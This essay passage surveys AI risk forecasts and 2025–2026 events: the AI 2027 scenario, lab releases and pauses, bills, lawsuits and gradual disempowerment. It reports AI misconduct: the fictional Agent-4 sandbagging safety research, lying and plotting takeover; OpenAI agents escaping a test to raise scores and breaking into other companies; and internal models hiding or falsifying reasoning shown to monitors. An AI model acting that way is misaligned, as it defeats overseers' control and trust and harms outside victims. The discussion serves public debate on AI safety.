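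Shorter-term questions are the best available substitute. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's forecasts for the years up to 2025. Superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low estimates of the risk from AI, which depend partly on AI improving slowly. It doesn't show that the experts' estimates are right, because someone can correctly predict AI's progress in mathematics and still be wrong about whether AI will kill anybody. Across all the short-term questions, people more worried about extinction were neither clearly better nor clearly worse at forecasting.

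A warning can also prevent forecasters from finding out whether it was correct. If governments read the AI Futures Project's update and agree on a pause in early 2027, no superhuman AI researcher will arrive that year. The forecast will then be neither right nor wrong, because its stated condition was not met, though some people will say the forecasters were wrong. Forecasters who give a single unconditional figure can't make this defence. They also have an awkward incentive, because their figure looks worse the more people act on the warning. Giving a separate figure for each course of action, as Ord did, avoids part of the problem, because a government can act on the difference between two figures without making either of them false.

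## What AI development in 2025 and 2026 shows

The scenario *AI 2027* also describes a different outcome for each course of action, in a story that splits into two endings at a single decision. Enough has happened since 2025 to ask whether people's real decisions about AI have resembled that one.

### The vote in *AI 2027*

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that leads the world in AI. By autumn 2027 an AI called Agent-4 does most of the company's research, and some staff suspect that it is working against them. Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as though it had been using part of its ability for sabotage. Tools for reading its internal activity also detect a lot of thinking about deception and takeover, but they sometimes give false alarms. A Chinese rival is two months behind OpenBrain.

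In the scenario *AI 2027*, humanity's survival depends on a vote by a committee of company executives and government officials, held after a whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, so two members switching sides would have reversed the decision. Researchers stop the copies of an AI called Agent-4 from sharing memories, question them separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the system down. Their next AI speeds up research about 20 times instead of 70, but they can read its reasoning. In the other ending, the AI company OpenBrain carries on, the government spreads the AI through the armed forces, and the AI eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon.

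Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because they found it the most plausible. They then went back to the vote and wrote the slowdown ending, which follows the course they thought most likely to leave people in control, though they don't recommend it as a plan. The slowdown ending leaves a small committee in command of a superintelligence, and things go well largely because the committee uses its power kindly. Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, which might itself be an existential catastrophe.

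The story is realistic in that the people who vote have ambiguous evidence and will lose a lot of power if they slow down. One company's large lead over its American rivals is less realistic. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a follow-up scenario, gives OpenBrain two competitors only a month behind, which is closer to how things stand. It also questions whether the company could shut Agent-4 down so easily.

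With rivals that close, one committee's vote would settle much less. The original story deals with this through a second decision, in which the president makes five trailing companies sell most of their computers to OpenBrain. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* has more branches, with ten endings that depend partly on whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one developer dominates.

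### Releases and pauses in 2026

In 2026 the companies made a series of decisions about what to release, who should have it first and when to pause. Nobody is known to have faced a single vote as consequential as OpenBrain's.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at breaking into software. An Anthropic manager said it could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. On 9 June, it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that would pass some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

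Anthropic gave up nine weeks of sales, and defenders got the tool before most attackers did. The decision changed the order of events but did not stop the technology from arriving. How much it helped depends on how quickly people can repair software, and they have been slow. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports a count of the company's public ledger in which 217 flaws (about 4%) had fixes and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers.

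In April, OpenAI was already finishing a model similar to the one Anthropic was holding back, as the founders of Mechanize would have predicted. But OpenAI also planned to give its model only to a small group of companies instead of selling it widely.

In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, trying to get a better score on a test, had escaped from it and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

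On 18 August OpenAI said it was pausing some further work because it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its own rules. Four days earlier Anthropic had concluded in a 186-page report that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards described there. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that neither company was stopping. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and thought the aim should be enough time to meet a reasonable standard rather than a fixed delay.

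OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting an AI to have the aims its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

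### Whether rivalry overrode concern

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September because he thought it and OpenAI were racing towards systems nobody could control. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Anthropic still continued to develop stronger models.

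In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). They said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

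These people know their companies well, but blaming competitors is also convenient, because a company can say for years that it would slow down if the others did, without doing so. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, noted that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a different letter that OpenAI also signed that summer. That letter, which 235 companies signed, defends "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Someone could sincerely support both letters, but no government can slow down the use of a model that is already on thousands of private computers.

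The companies' caution may also have a commercial explanation. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on ever larger models may no longer be the best sales pitch. If so, a slower pace would be weak evidence of self-denial, much like the decision not to build Teller's oversized bomb. It would also be easier to sustain, because the companies would be giving up little.

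Pauses happened despite competition, but those of known length lasted weeks, and OpenAI's announcement in August did not lead Anthropic to follow. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. If he is right, the staff had some power over the decision because the company still needed them.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

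By November 2026, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills (2026) reported this in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on 24 November, citing more than two dozen sources. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these internal models had been hard or impossible to contain in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how common each view is.

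OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks. It said it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic's point about internal models matters because some staff want the companies to keep future models for their own use. That would keep a powerful tool from criminals, but it would not stop the model from escaping or helping to build a more dangerous successor. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic did not plan to release but used heavily for programming and generating data. A company that stops releasing models may appear to have stopped developing them, while its research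 speeds up and fewer outsiders can examine it.

Mills's report also makes the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* look harder to reach. In that ending, researchers regain control by building an AI whose reasoning they can read. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Companies could still choose to build more readable systems, as OpenBrain does in the scenario, but they would probably have to accept weaker ones for a while.

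### What governments and courts have decided

In September the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Later that month the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

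Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

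Neither the American nor the Chinese government has published a binding commitment to slow down, and neither can yet check what the other is doing. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese approaches to American diplomats are still leading nowhere in August 2027. But the real governments were talking almost a year earlier than that, which counts a little against the view that rivalry rules out cooperation.

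In the United States, members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They differ in what else they would do:

| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
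| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harm to outsiders, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of them was law in early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act would come closest to covering models that companies keep for themselves, but most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, they would start in July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to have overtaken the best human AI researchers before then.

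The executive branch can act faster. For example, its decision to cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models was binding on the company. It also reviews new models, but the process is voluntary and it hasn't published the details. Investors told Axios, in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), that they wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned that companies might learn to game any tests the rules relied on.

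On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity. The lawsuit doesn't require anyone to stop unless a judge grants an order, and an order would apply only to these companies, so a Chinese developer could continue.

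Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and in September a federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one. That ruling has force, though Anthropic has requested another hearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The case concerns how a customer uses AI rather than how fast anyone develops it, but it shows that a company can be penalized for insisting on restrictions.

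### Whether anyone could stop

MIRI's researchers think governments could together stop the most dangerous AI work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe AI.

Kokotajlo's team now favours a long slowdown. In their later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China make a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that he wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026).

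Each side would need to be confident that the other was keeping its promise, and *AI 2027* discusses several ways to check. Inspectors could make sure that the chips were switched off, which is the simplest method but also the most expensive. Governments could instead attach tamper-resistant devices that report what the chips are doing. Either country might hide a few computers, but a secret site with 5% of the country's former computing power could do research only about 5% as fast, so a year's progress would take about 20 years. This is reassuring if progress depends mainly on computing power, but less so if the hidden researchers find methods that need much less of it.

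Amodei's published view changed during 2026. In January he doubted that slowing AI development was realistic. He argued that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) quotes him calling AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would struggle to restrain it at all. Quartz quoted his description of the coming period as "turbulent and inevitable".

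By June Amodei was urging governments to get their "slow and rickety policy apparatus" moving, and Anthropic became the first leading company to call for a way to pause worldwide. In September Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason he gave was that progress had become much faster since the summer. He still expected progress to seem fast, whereas MIRI wants a halt.

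His change of mind is evidence that a person can quickly stop believing in inevitability, even with a great deal of money at stake. It is weaker evidence that the person's behaviour will change. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) was struck by the growing agreement among the industry's leaders, but expected the international coordination that Pachocki also called for to be difficult.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) take a different position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society, but think the timing will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. A hospital can buy a better diagnostic system in a day and then spend years changing its procedures, training staff and settling who is liable for mistakes. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with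 checkable answers, such as proofs, and its abilities on open-ended tasks. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which would help whether or not anyone slows AI development.

If they are right, people have longer to choose than the AI Futures Project thinks. Their argument is persuasive for most of the economy, but AI companies can change their own procedures quickly. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. An AI that breaks into other people's computers, as one did at Hugging Face, also doesn't have to wait for them to adopt it. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy therefore offers less protection against loss of control than against sudden mass unemployment.

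### Gradual disempowerment

Slow adoption could also be dangerous. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI rebels, through a long series of decisions to let AI do what it does better than people.

Kulveit and colleagues first explain why large systems serve people today. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because she earns wages herself. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gives even dictators a reason to educate their subjects and keep them fairly content. Ideas need people to spread them, so an ideology that destroys its followers tends to die out. Voting and boycotts help too, but Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate how much this everyday dependence on people helps, because nobody has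 ever seen a society without it.

AI could make humanity's survival stop depending on human choices. Suppose firms run by people start with half of a market, and each year a tenth of their customers leave for cheaper firms run by AI. The firms run by people would have 17% of the market after ten years and 6% after twenty. Each customer only wanted a lower price, and nobody decided that AI should run the industry. Similarly, a government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens.

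People might try to use one kind of power to protect another, for example by voting for laws that keep human workers in their jobs. But companies that have grown rich from AI could spend money to change both the laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think it isn't enough for each AI system to do what its owner wants, since the owners are also under pressure.

In the milder version, people stay comfortable but lose their influence, while a growing share of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many of them can't afford what they need to live.

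Some of this can be measured in workers' share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60% of American output for more than a century. On a narrower measure, employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of national income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). 2026 may be the first full year below half since records began in 1929. The theory would predict this fall, but workers' share can shrink for many reasons, and a fall of this size leaves people far from powerless.

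In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues the same thing could happen even if AI were entirely benevolent. Once AI makes better decisions than we do, choosing for ourselves means accepting worse results, and people who stop deciding gradually lose the skill. He compares this to a court appointing a guardian for an adult who can't manage her own affairs, with all of humanity as the ward. Krook assumes that nothing could make up for such a loss of autonomy, so his argument will be less alarming to people who would gladly give up some autonomy for a benefit like a cure for cancer.

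Handing decisions to AI leads to an existential catastrophe only if people permanently lose every realistic way to regain their influence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the AI and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An airline that lets software fly its planes can still choose to switch it off while it employs pilots who practise landing by hand. If it dismisses them and their skills disappear from the industry, it may keep the legal right to switch the software off but be unable to use it.

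### Conflict and opposition

Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards powerlessness with surprisingly little protest. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička argues that this makes the scenario implausible, because it includes plenty of feedback that worsens the slide but hardly any that counters it.

People have often resisted machines that threatened their livelihoods. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811–12, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička expects larger conflicts as AI spreads, perhaps between people whose income depends on it and people it has displaced. He also expects results to vary by place, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. Humans would lose power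 worldwide only if the laws and institutions in all these places failed to prevent it.

He uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to change its course. Such reactions could come before the technology does, so predictions of superintelligence might help prevent it. There were at least small signs of such reactions in 2026, when employees signed petitions and resigned, nonprofits went to court, and politicians drafted bills, all partly because of systems that did not exist yet.

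Opposition can fail, though. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and that a revolt might strengthen the people it was aimed at. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that employers will stop needing workers. OpenAI's researchers may have been able to influence its pause in August because the company could not easily do without them. If AI takes over most of their work, the company may be able to manage without the next group that threatens to resign.

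Both arguments therefore suggest that the timing of people's objections matters a great deal. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that humanity would lose its power smoothly or everywhere at once, but less reason to think that people could still win if they objected only after losing their jobs and influence.

### Whether people should hand decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI industry leaders publicly disagreed about whether handing power to AI would be wrong. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, let superintelligent AI make decisions for it. The article also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

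Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

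The employees have a serious case. If an AI were reliably wiser than any government, insisting on human decisions could lead to many deaths, just as a patient may die if she overrules a good surgeon. But a patient can check a surgeon's record and choose a different surgeon, whereas nobody can currently check whether a superintelligent AI has the aims it appears to have, and a mistake might be impossible to reverse. This is a strong argument against handing over power now, even if some future AI would deserve it.

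Amodei's distinction is useful, but it doesn't fully answer Kulveit and colleagues. A city might hand AI its bus timetables, then its school places, policing and budget, and each would look like a task. After enough of these handovers, the mayor would still hold office and sign the papers, but the AI would be governing the city. Wang and Altman have the same problem, because their companies also compete to sell AI that does more and more of people's work. To keep people in charge, someone would have to check from time to time whether the city could still run its schools without the AI.
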